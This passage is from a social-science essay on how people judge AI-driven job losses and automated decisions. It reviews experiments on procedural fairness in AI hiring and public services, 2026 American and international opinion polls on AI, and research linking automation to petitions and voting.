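Researchers could run the missing experiment without much difficulty by extending the tables from the four-country study. The new rows would cover the firm's profits, its severance pay, its notice period and whether workers had a say in the plan. Profits would probably have a large effect, as they did in the Canadian telephone survey. Severance should make the decision seem fairer if people think of a job as an entitlement that a firm can buy out. The effect of consultation is harder to predict, because it did little in the Swedish policy experiments but more in the wind-farm one, and a layoff affects people more directly than a policy or a wind farm does.

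Judgments of fairness probably also depend on whether people think the company is being honest. *The Majority of Employees See 'AI Layoffs' As an Excuse* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2026) reports a Harris Poll survey for the careers firm INTOO, in which nearly 70% of American workers said they believe companies often use "AI layoffs" as an excuse for cutting costs. Under dual entitlement, this suspicion matters a great deal. A firm that says AI has left it no choice is claiming to protect its profit, but a worker who doesn't believe it sees a healthy firm taking away a job to earn more. Earlier research found that excuses worked better than justifications, but that may not hold for an excuse that most of the audience has already heard and doubts.

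Employers already differ in how they handle these layoffs. In Just Capital's 2026 survey, *23% of Execs Have No Plans for Displaced Workers*, 27% of corporate leaders reported giving advance notice of layoffs caused by AI. Among laid-off workers surveyed by the job-search company Resume Genius, 41% had received no severance or other support. Researchers could compare laid-off workers who got notice or severance with those who didn't to see how the workers themselves react, which hypothetical scenarios can't show. But firms that give notice probably also pay better and treat their staff better in other ways, which could affect those reactions.

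## What do people want from a process in which AI judges them?

Experiments on automation have mostly left out how the company reaches its decision. Researchers have studied procedure more closely where an AI system judges individuals, such as job applicants. One recent experiment varied the procedure and the system's accuracy independently, which lets us compare how much people value each.

### Choosing a hiring system

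Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, ran a conjoint experiment with 1,919 Americans looking for work, three-quarters of whom said that AI had evaluated them before. Each person saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and picked the one they would rather be evaluated by. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and which, if any, of four features they offered: an explanation, a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out), a human review after a rejection (an appeal) and an independent audit for bias.

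| Feature | Rise in the chance that people choose the system | Change in that rise when wrongful rejections go from 10% to 30% (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides with AI's help, instead of AI alone | 0.272 | −0.046 (−0.067 to −0.025) |
| Appeal | 0.156 | +0.001 (−0.020 to 0.022) |
| Opt-out | 0.129 | +0.005 (−0.016 to 0.026) |
| Explanation | 0.128 | +0.010 (−0.011 to 0.030) |
| Bias audit | 0.068 | +0.012 (−0.009 to 0.032) |
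| 10% wrongful rejections instead of 30% | 0.285 | |

People valued having a human decide about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. No other single feature mattered nearly as much, but if the effects can be added together, people valued an appeal and an opt-out combined as much as that cut.

### Does an appeal matter only because it corrects mistakes?

The option to appeal raised a system's chance of being chosen by roughly 0.15, whether its error rate was 10% or 30%. If people wanted appeals only to undo mistakes, the option should have mattered more at the higher error rate. Appeals that reversed half of all wrongful rejections would help 5 in every 100 qualified applicants at the 10% rate and 15 at the 30% rate. Each percentage point off the error rate raised a system's chance of being chosen by about 0.014, so the option to appeal should have raised it by about 0.07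 in the first case and 0.21 in the second.

Because a study can miss a real difference, Wang and colleagues used an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, they decided that a change of less than 0.05 in either direction would be too small to matter, then checked whether the whole 90% interval around each estimate lay inside those limits. The appeal, the opt-out, the explanation and the audit all passed, and the appeal and the opt-out would have passed with limits of 0.03. The 0.05 limit is a judgement, but the rise of 0.14 in the example above would be far outside it.

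Even if people expected appeals to be less effective, a wish to have mistakes corrected would not fully explain how much they valued them. If that were all they wanted, appeals would have to reverse fewer than about 8% of wrongful rejections for their value to rise by no more than 0.022. An appeal that weak would be worth only about 0.01 when the error rate is 10%, but people valued it at about fifteen times that.

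People therefore seem to want an appeal partly for reasons unrelated to how often the system is wrong. They may value it for its own sake, as a sign of respect, much as the students in Lind's experiment valued giving an opinion too late to change anything. Wang and colleagues think their results are consistent with this, but list other explanations the experiment can't rule out. Applicants may trust appeals less at a firm whose system makes many mistakes, which would cancel out the greater need for them. They may also take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests.

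Two other explanations fit. Respondents may value an appeal because they want the job, not because they want respect. An appeal gives every rejected applicant a second chance, including those the system rejected correctly, and the number of correctly rejected applicants does not depend on how many qualified applicants it rejects. Alternatively, respondents may have counted the features marked "available" and picked the system with more of them. Earlier research suggests that six features and eight choices are few enough to avoid such shortcuts. But respondents valued the opt-out just as much when a human was already making the decision. It should have been at least partly redundant then, so this looks more like counting features than weighing them.

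Human involvement failed the equivalence test. Its value was about 0.29 when the system wrongly rejected 10% or 20% of qualified applicants, but about 0.24 when it wrongly rejected 30%. If people wanted human involvement to correct errors, its value should have risen. The fall was not significant in a second standard statistical model, so it may not be real. People also slightly preferred a human who decided after seeing AI suggestions to one who saw only the applicants AI had let through. That preference did not grow with the error rate, although only the first arrangement lets a human notice good applicants whom AI would have rejected.

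The experiment has other limits. Respondents came from an online panel that does not represent all job seekers, and they chose between hypothetical systems without the option of refusing both. The experiment attached no time or expense to any feature and did not specify its quality, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. A real human decision-maker may also approve whatever the AI suggests.

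Respondents also rated whether employers have the right to decide this way, a measure of perceived legitimacy. The average was 2.85 out of 5, lower than the 3.24 average for intention to apply to such employers. An employer that receives plenty of applications therefore shouldn't conclude that applicants accept its system.

### Visas and parking permits

People cared much less about human involvement in an earlier British experiment. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, surveyed 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT. Respondents chose between pairs of AI-assisted systems for deciding on work visas and then on parking permits. The table compares the results with those from the hiring experiment. The parking ranges cover two kinds of permit, one based on where people live and the other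 on their needs.

| Feature | Hiring, US 2026 | Work visas, UK 2019 | Parking permits, UK 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about 20 points higher | 0.285 | 0.18 | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Appeal | 0.156 | 0.09 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| More human involvement | 0.272 | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Explanation, or information about the algorithm | 0.128 | 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Cost of £10 instead of £1,000 (visas) or £100 (parking) | not tested | 0.20 | 0.18 |

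Accuracy and cost mattered most in Britain, as Horvath and colleagues emphasise, but the right to appeal also mattered in both experiments. It was worth about half as much as a 20-point gain in accuracy for hiring and visas, and nearly as much as that gain or more for parking. Fairness ratings followed a similar pattern, with accuracy and appeals mattering more than human involvement.

The results on human involvement probably differ mostly because of the wording. In the British experiment, an administrator processed the application in every version, and the algorithm's share of the decision ranged from 100% down to 25%. A 75% share of a decision is hard to picture, and no version stated plainly that AI would decide alone, as the hiring experiment did. This explanation fits *Humans versus machines* (2022), in which Kern, Gerdon and colleagues found that people accepted a combination of human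 and algorithm as readily as a human alone, but were less accepting of an algorithm alone. People seem to want a human to be responsible for the decision, and beyond that they may not care much how large the algorithm's share is.

People also don't always want officials to have more say. When local officials had wide discretion over who needed a parking permit, respondents liked systems with 25% human involvement slightly more than systems with none, but they liked systems with more than 25% no better than those with none. They may have worried about favouritism, though they weren't asked about it.

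Respondents in the British experiment were judging decisions about other people's visas, which may have made accuracy and cost seem more important. Bansak and Paulson's *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (2024) describes an American experiment, also on decisions about others, in which about 9,000 people compared human and algorithmic decision-makers that either released defendants before trial or approved bank loans. On average, people preferred humans to algorithms with the same record, but opinions varied widely. The cost to society, meaning crimes by released defendants or unpaid loans, mattered most to respondents.

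Fairness between racial groups mattered least to respondents. They valued removing a 20-point gap between the rates at which judges or algorithms wrongly jailed white and minority defendants about as much as lowering both rates by three points. Respondents had to work out the gap themselves from two figures in a table, so some may have missed it. But *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) also found that support for algorithms designed to affect groups equally fell sharply as they became less accurate than the alternative. The low value that job seekers placed on a bias audit fits both results.

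### After people know the result

The job seekers chose a system before knowing what it would decide about them, and people judge a system differently once they know. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told workers on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks that the site was testing an algorithm to award a valuable qualification. They then randomly told each worker that the algorithm had passed or failed them. Workers who passed rated the algorithm as fairer, and the result they received affected ratings more than learning whether the algorithm made more errors about some demographic groups than others.

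The most complete evidence of this kind comes from Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), *AI Resource Allocation*. They asked 929 people in Germany to imagine AI allocating work tasks, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places. Participants stated what they wanted, and a random half of the decisions gave it to them. Getting what they wanted raised their rating of the result's fairness by about 1.4 points on a five-point scale, and their willingness to accept the decision by about 0.7. It also raised their rating of the procedure's fairness by about 0.8, although the procedure was the same either way. The Swedish experiments on policy decisions found the same bias.

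Some participants also received a brief or technical explanation of how the system worked. Neither kind improved any rating or helped losers more than winners. In the formula for combining process and outcome, both *c* and *d* were therefore close to zero, which contradicts the usual pattern that Brockner and Wiesenfeld described. But an explanation is only one part of a fair procedure, and Esch and colleagues did not test voice or a right to correct mistakes. Participants also knew that the decisions would not affect them.

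People may change their minds about wanting a human to decide once a decision goes against them. *For me or against me?* reports six experiments with 2,794 participants. People who received an unfavourable decision thought AI had been fairer than a human because they saw it as unemotional, and they reacted less badly when AI had decided. Reminding them that AI can be biased narrowed the difference. This resembles the finding that losing a job to a robot threatens people's self-worth less than losing it to another person. If the experimental results also hold for job applications, applicants would choose a human beforehand but feel less aggrieved if AI rejected them. An employer could use this to argue for removing humans, but applicants who would rather have a human decide might reasonably object.

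### Reasons that fit the case

Explanations do make a difference when they concern the particular person. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany official letters about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and a university application. Some letters carried an official's signature and others stated that the decision was fully automated. The letter about daycare refused the mother a place and gave one of the following:

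- no reason at all
- a statement that the authority follows the applicable regulations
- the general criteria for allocating places
- the criteria and the reason for this refusal, which was that the daycare centres she chose had no places left
- the criteria and what would have changed the result, which was applying to centres further from home

The table shows how much each kind of reason raised fairness ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with giving no reason, averaged over the three types of letter.

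| Reason given | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Reason for this decision | +0.82 | +1.22 |
| What would have changed it | +0.74 | +1.10 |

Readers thought human decisions were fairer than automated ones under every kind of explanation. The gap was about half a point or more without an individual reason, but only about 0.2 points with one. For the university and refugee letters, the gap was not statistically significant when an individual reason was given. This suggests that people dislike automated decisions partly because they suspect nobody has looked at their case. A specific reason is evidence that their case was considered, whether by a person or a machine.

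These results look inconsistent with Esch's, in which explanations had no effect. One likely reason for the difference is that Esch's explanations described how the system weighed everyone's requests but didn't tell losers why they in particular had lost. Another is that Henning and Langenbach's participants were reading letters to strangers, and people are more easily satisfied by a reason when it concerns somebody else's child.

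Reasons can also raise fairness ratings while telling people almost nothing. Merely stating that an authority follows the regulations raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points, even though it has to follow them anyway. The experiment used simple decisions with clear causes, but a system that combines hundreds of weak statistical signals may have no equally short and truthful reason to give. An authority that wants high ratings would then have an incentive to make up a reason.

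### From one applicant to a whole society

Most of what people valued in these experiments depends on there being a decision about a particular person. A rejected applicant can appeal, but a translator whose clients gradually switch to AI has no decision to appeal and nobody to appeal to. Appeals also work by correcting mistakes, and many losses from AI won't be mistakes. If a firm halves its graduate intake because AI now does much of the work, a perfect appeals process could change which graduates get the remaining jobs, but not how many jobs there are.

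The audit is the easiest feature of the hiring experiment to apply to a whole society, because a government can check a technology's effects on an occupation or a region without identifying in advance everyone who will lose out. But job seekers valued it least. They might value it more as citizens than as applicants, since a check on averages does little for any one applicant. Wang and colleagues had no comparison group of onlookers, but Bansak and Paulson's respondents were onlookers, and they also put group fairness last.

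Someone who dislikes one employer's system can usually apply somewhere else, and that choice is itself a form of control. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows whether people would value the procedure the same way if they couldn't go elsewhere. An appeal might matter more to people with no alternative, or they might dismiss it as a token gesture. Most people would be in that position in a society-wide transition, since they couldn't easily leave an economy that uses AI.

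For a whole society, the closest equivalent to an appeal is probably a say in which uses of AI to allow. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, argue that the democratic legitimacy of AI in legal proceedings is in doubt if citizens have no such say. This is a claim about normative legitimacy, and their survey did not test whether having a say would make people more accepting. They asked 488 Germans about a rent dispute in which AI advises both sides and then settles the case without a judge. Those who thought AI's recommendations were fair and unbiased were more likely to think the benefits outweighed the risks. But all the factors in the analysis, including age, education and politics, together explained only 11% of the variation in people's answers. The fairness questions also asked whether AI was trustworthy, so they partly measured general approval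 of AI.

In 2020 Californians rejected a plan to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, after opponents spent about $10 million on a campaign that portrayed the algorithms as discriminatory. According to Bansak and Paulson, the result surprised much of the state's political elite because cash bail had long been unpopular there. In Bansak and Paulson's own experiment, racial disparity was the least important consideration. Voters may have rejected the plan for reasons other than the campaign's message. But comparing percentages in a survey table is very different from voting after months of hearing that a system is rigged.

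## What do people object to in AI, and is it unfairness?

The Californians who voted on the bail plan were judging one use of AI. Pollsters usually ask about AI as a whole, and by late 2026 Americans were more often negative than positive about it. The reasons are harder to establish. People may dislike AI because they expect to lose their jobs, distrust AI companies or fear for human survival, and only some of these objections are about fairness.

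### How negative is opinion?

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

Other pollsters asked different questions. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports on an October Ipsos poll for ABC and The Washington Post. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a telephone poll released in September. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives the October results from the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

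| Poll | What people judged | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | AI in daily life | 52% more concerned | 37% equally concerned and excited | 9% more excited |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Effect on society | 57% bad | | 42% good |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Effect on them personally | 49% bad | | 50% good |
| Quinnipiac | Effect on day-to-day life | 53% more harm | 13% no opinion | 34% more good |
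| AP-NORC | Speed of development | 64% too fast | 27% about right | 8% too slow |

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly recruited respondents. All five had more negative answers than positive ones, but the margin depended heavily on whether people could choose a middle answer.

In Pew's survey, concerned respondents outnumber excited ones by nearly six to one, while in the ABC poll only about 1.4 people say "bad" for each one who says "good". If everyone in Pew's middle group (37%) had been forced to take a side, about seven in eight of them would have had to choose the positive one to match the ABC poll's split. The two questions differ, so this is only an illustration, but many people in that middle group are probably closer to accepting AI than to rejecting it.

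Other polls also found mixed feelings, including YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Wording matters even more for extreme risks. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while in the ABC poll, 33% thought there was a high risk of extinction. Both results can be accurate, since people may worry about something they think is unlikely.

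### What each question measures

Some of these questions are about AI's total effect, and others about who gains, what will happen to the respondent, or who makes the decisions.

| What it measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Total gains | 34% see a big chance that AI will make everyday tasks easier (ABC) |
| Total gains | 71% expect fewer jobs over 20 years and 5% expect more (Pew) |
| Who gains | 54% see a high risk of greater economic inequality (ABC) |
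| Who gains | 51% think AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries and 7% think it will narrow it (Pew) |
| Personal gain or loss | 50% think AI is good for them and 49% think it is bad (ABC) |
| Who decides | 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (Quinnipiac) |
| Who decides | 67% disapprove of President Trump's handling of AI (AP-NORC) |

In the ABC poll, 57% of respondents thought AI was bad for society and 49% thought it was bad for them. Because the same people answered both questions, at least 8% thought AI was bad for society without thinking it was bad for themselves, and the true share could be much larger. These people don't object simply because they expect to lose from AI. Their objection may not be about fairness either, since they may expect society as a whole to be worse off.

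The question about jobs is hard to classify because someone who expects fewer jobs may think the country will be poorer, fear for their own job, or think it wrong that some people lose their livelihoods so that others can get richer. Only the last of these is about distributive fairness. So the most common worry about AI doesn't show which view of public acceptance is right.

The question about economic inequality is closer to fairness, but people can expect inequality without thinking it unjust. Someone who thinks inventors deserve their fortunes, for example, could expect more inequality and be content with it. In the ABC poll, people at different income levels were about equally likely to see a high risk of inequality. If poorer people were thinking mainly of their own likely losses, they would probably have chosen that answer more often. The question about rich and poor countries, which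 Pew Research Center asked in the same June survey, has even less to do with respondents' own finances.

About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said that keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important to the government, and nearly as many said so about protecting workers. Most also gave high priority to growing the economy, but only about half gave it to promoting innovation. People evidently want growth, but they agree more widely on preventing losses.

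### Trust in those who decide

Anthropic (2026), the AI company that makes the Claude models, commissioned the largest survey on who should make decisions about AI. The survey asked 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 whom they trusted to decide how AI is developed and used.

| Institution | Share who trusted it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
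| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees AI, but this result doesn't seem to make the company look good. The sample is a bigger concern because it came from YouGov's online panel, which people sign up for themselves. Roser excluded such surveys because they can be badly biased. Anthropic's margin of error of 0.6 points covers only random sampling error, not this bias.

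AI companies came last, but only five points behind the federal government, and no institution had the trust of a majority. So the 15% reflects distrust of powerful institutions in general as well as of AI companies in particular. Moving decisions from the companies to the government would not automatically gain the public's confidence.

Trust looks even lower in some polls about individuals. According to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to act responsibly with AI. About 70% distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Some respondents may not have known who Amodei was, so their lack of trust may not reflect a grievance against him.

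Distrust is also only indirectly a judgement about procedure. People may think profit biases the companies, which would breach one of Leventhal's criteria for a fair process, but they may equally think the companies are incompetent or expect to dislike whatever they decide. The remedies people favour help somewhat in telling these explanations apart. In Anthropic's survey, the most popular ways to make AI serve humanity were holding companies legally liable for harm (47% put this in their top three) and putting safety ahead of growth (44%), while 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power. Liability would let people get redress after harm but would not give them a say beforehand.

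### Which belief matters most?

A worry can be common without being an important cause of people's overall opinion. In the ABC poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 57% thought AI was bad for society. At least 22% must have held both views (65 + 57 − 100), but the share could be as high as 57% if everyone who thought AI was bad for society also saw a high risk to jobs. If the answers were unrelated, it would be about 37%. The published percentages are consistent with all three cases, so they don't show whether the two views are related.

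To separate the causes, researchers would need each person's answers to all the questions, so that they could estimate an equation like this one:

overall view = a + b₁ × expected total gain + b₂ × fairness of the shares + b₃ × own gain or loss + b₄ × fairness of the process

Pollsters mostly publish their results one question at a time, broken down by age, party or use of AI, which is not enough to estimate how strongly fairness and other concerns each predict opinions of AI. Earlier research on related subjects gives no consistent answer, since fairness was the best predictor of opinion in Stantcheva's surveys on taxes but not in those on trade.

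Comparing groups of people is a weaker test, but it can rule out some simple explanations.

**Fear of job losses.** Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% to 71%, while the share who were mainly concerned about AI rose only from 51% to 52%. Pew found that these views differ widely by age.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | Mainly concerned, 2024 | Mainly concerned, 2026 |
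|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | 59% | 59% |

The more pessimistic an age group became about jobs, the more its concern about AI grew. Both rose most among the under-30s, who are starting their careers. This is the best sign in these polls that job fears drive opinion about AI. But there are only four age groups, the smaller changes could be due to chance, and something else could have made young people gloomier about both.

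Job fears may explain why young people's opinions changed, but they can't explain why some age groups were more negative than others in 2026. People over 65 were the least likely to expect job losses but the most likely to be concerned, presumably for other reasons, since most of them have retired. People aged 50 to 64 were nearly as pessimistic about jobs as the young but were the least concerned.

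Worry about job losses also explains little of the difference between the parties. In Anthropic's survey, 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans shared this worry.

**Inequality and party.** Some other beliefs differ much more between the parties, as the ABC poll shows.

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 58% | 47% |
| High risk of more inequality | 66% | 57% | 36% |
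| High risk that people lose the ability to make their own decisions | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% |

Democrats and Republicans differ most on inequality, by 30 points. This is what one would expect if beliefs about distribution shape people's overall view of AI. But Democrats worry more than Republicans about inequality in general, so their answers may reflect their politics rather than their reasons for disliking AI.

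Political loyalty can also change what people believe about AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity. By late 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Both groups had seen the same advances in AI, so the difference must come partly from what they read or how they feel about the people in charge. A Republican president who opposes slowing AI down gives Democrats a reason to worry that Republicans don't share.

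**Safety fears.** Warnings about rogue AI agents became prominent shortly before Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, but Americans' expectations of AI in their daily lives barely changed. In September, 53% expected it to do more harm than good, compared with 55% in March, and 34% expected more good both times. This is a rough test, but if safety fears were a major influence on this judgement, the warnings should have made it more negative. Safety fears may still affect what people want done. In September, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, another 47% wanted them to slow down, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these delayed development. The question about daily life may also be a poor measure of safety fears, because a person could expect AI to be useful every day until it becomes dangerous.

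**Dislike of the products.** Rainie and Anderson (2026) report in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 65% of American adults had used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. In Pew's surveys, concern rose by only two points between 2025 and 2026. Using AI has not won the public over, but there is no sign of a mass reaction against the products. Many users were uneasy about their own habits, and 51% admitted to feeling lazy or taking easy shortcuts at least some of the time.

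In Anthropic's figures, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who never used it. But daily users were also 16 points less likely to worry about people becoming dependent on AI, which suggests that a generally favourable attitude to AI explains both differences. People who already like AI are more likely to use it. The British ChatGPT experiment avoided this problem by encouraging a randomly chosen group to use ChatGPT, and its users became more positive.

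About 6% of the people in Anthropic's survey used AI daily both at work and at home. They worried less than other people about every harm listed and trusted every institution more, including AI companies. But 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of all respondents. If people wanted rules only because they disliked AI, its heaviest users should have been less likely to want them. I think this is the strongest hint in the polls that people care about who makes decisions about AI, separately from what they expect to gain from it. However, these users could also want rules for practical reasons, such as protecting their own privacy.

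**Loss of purpose.** Some objections have nothing to do with income or safety. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 69% thought AI would weaken bonds between people. Given a choice of two statements, 64% agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, while 36% agreed that it would help them find greater purpose by freeing them from most routine tasks. The two statements weren't equivalent, since the first describes a much bigger change. A fair share of the money and a fair hearing might not satisfy a person with this objection. In the town of 100, the translator might turn down the full 50 units because she liked translating.

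### Are other countries different?

A 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries found that about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned about AI (*How People Around the World View AI*), compared with 16% in South Korea and 19% in India (Axios, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, 2025).

Two 2026 surveys, each covering 37 countries, found similar patterns in who worries most about AI. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) found that optimism outweighed concern overall, but that worry was high in Western countries. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) found pessimism about jobs and inequality, with concern most widespread in rich countries. The two results are compatible if many people expect AI to eliminate jobs and still feel hopeful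 about it.

The United States fits the theory that job fears cause hostility. It was the third most pessimistic country on jobs, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), and one of the two most concerned countries in the 2025 survey. But job fears are so widespread that they probably can't explain most of the difference between, say, Italy and South Korea.

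Expected total gains look like a better explanation. GZERO Media (2026) describes a poll in which Americans and Canadians were the most negative about AI's effect on society, followed by the French, British and Germans. Nigerians were the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. The article linked this optimism to hopes for economic growth and better access to opportunities. People who have seen living standards rise quickly have more reason to expect benefits from a new technology, and may also have less to lose.

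Vietnam doesn't fit easily with the view that people turn against AI because they have no say. It is a one-party state whose citizens have little formal influence over national policy, yet they are among the most hopeful about AI. However, Vietnamese people may trust their government and so might see the process as fair, or some may be reluctant to criticise the government to a pollster. Trust in one's own government does seem common. Pew's 2025 report found that people more often trusted their own country to regulate AI than they trusted the United States or China to do so.

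Wealth does not determine concern about AI either, since South Korea is a rich democracy with very little concern. The rankings are also fragile, as Brazil was among the most concerned countries in one poll and among the most positive in another. With only a few dozen countries, which also differ in age, media and how people answer surveys, nobody can isolate one cause.

### The question pollsters rarely ask

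Hardly any of these polls measure procedural fairness. They include questions about whom people trust and how fast AI should develop, but none of the figures above comes from a question about whether the people affected by AI have had a chance to be heard, or whether those in charge have considered their views. The AP-NORC poll came close only through a remark to a reporter. A Minnesota truck driver who was worried about losing work to self-driving trucks said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." This could be a complaint about having no voice, or just a realistic view of what one driver can do.

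The closest thing to a question about process is one about human involvement in decisions. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that Americans were generally willing to let AI handle administrative and medical tasks but largely wanted a human to review its work. People were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims. A claims decision can leave someone with a large bill, and the insurer profits by refusing, so people may have wanted protection from a biased decision-maker. They may also have wanted someone to catch mistakes, or a better chance of being paid. These motives were also hard to separate in the hiring experiment.

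A better survey could ask respondents separately whether people like them had a say in a particular decision about AI, whether they expect to gain from it, and whether they accept it. People who dislike the result would probably still report having less say, as the parents in Suburbia did. Pollsters could reduce that problem by telling a random half of respondents that the government had consulted the affected workers and the other half that it had not.

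## When does disapproval turn into votes, protest or sabotage?

Disapproval of AI becomes backlash only when people act on it. Telling a pollster that AI is bad for society does not slow it down, and most people who disapprove of something never act. One experiment measured how many do, and events in 2026 then tested its conclusions.

### From an opinion to a signature

In October and early November 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about automation and AI (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). They offered each person a choice of three petitions on Change.org, one for promoting the technology, one for protecting workers from it, and one for doing both.

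| Step towards action | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Expected AI to reduce the number of jobs | 66% |
| Wanted politicians to intervene | 64% |
| Said they would sign a petition | 43% |
| Signed one | about 3% |

Only about one in 14 of those who said they would sign did. Part of the drop comes from the survey's design, because the polling company allowed a link to the petition only at the end, when many people had presumably lost interest. Even so, signing takes much less effort than going to a protest. The researchers calculate that the 3% would still mean 6.8 million signatures if all Americans behaved the same way.

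The optimists were the least likely to sign after saying they would. About a quarter of the people who said they would sign chose the petition to promote the technology, but it received only 12% of the signatures. The petition to protect workers received 36%, and the balanced one 52%. The winners in the town of 100 would probably not turn out either.

Before offering the petitions, the researchers showed most participants a statement by an invented politician. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with people who read no statement.

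| Statement about AI and automation | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | no clear change |

A pessimistic speech made people want more from politicians but no more willing to act themselves. The other two speeches made people slightly less willing to act. Two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. Battiston and colleagues concluded that politicians had good reason to avoid talking about AI, and that AI might not divide voters as earlier economic shocks had.

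By November 2026 American politicians were no longer avoiding the issue, and candidates for governor and Congress campaigned on data centres, the warehouses full of computers that run AI. The prediction about polarisation held up better. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup poll from March 2026 in which majorities in every party opposed a local data centre, although 56% of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39% of Republicans.

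The experiment probably underestimated how many people would act because its fictional politician spoke in general terms about jobs, productivity and policy, while the 2026 campaigns were about a particular building, a power bill and a vote on a known date. AI had also become much more capable by then, which may explain part of the gap.

### How robots changed elections

People can also react to machines at the ballot box without mentioning them. Most of the research on this concerns industrial robots. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, compared American local labour markets in the 2016 presidential election, using a measure of this kind:

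exposure to robots = sum over all industries of (share of local workers in the industry × robots added per 1,000 workers in that industry)

If the car industry adds 50 robots per 1,000 workers, a town where 20% of workers make cars scores 10 for that industry, and a town where 2% do scores 1. The measure depends on robot adoption across the whole industry rather than on local firms' choices, so a badly run local factory can't distort it much.

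Donald Trump did better in the more exposed areas. Frey, Berger and Chen calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure had not risen in the years before the election. Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so even a small effect could have decided the result, as could many other small influences.

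*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) linked robots to radical-right votes in 13 western European countries. Someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now drive a van, so their current job hides the loss. The study therefore used characteristics such as education and region to predict what work people would probably have done before robots spread. *The "losers of automation"* (Im, Mayer, Palier and Rovny, 2019) also found a link between automation risk and radical-right voting, mainly among people who were just about managing on their income.

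*Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, 2022) followed British workers from 1997 to 2017 as their industries invested in computers. Digital technology raised the pay of moderately and highly educated workers, and these workers became more likely to vote, to support the governing party and to support the Conservatives. This supports the view that gains produce acceptance. It also suggests that a technology can cause a backlash among some voters and still make the government more secure overall, if enough people gain.

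AI might change that balance, because it threatens many of the educated workers who gained from computers. None of these researchers measured whether voters thought automation was unfair, so the results are equally consistent with anger about injustice and loss of income.

### Blaming foreigners

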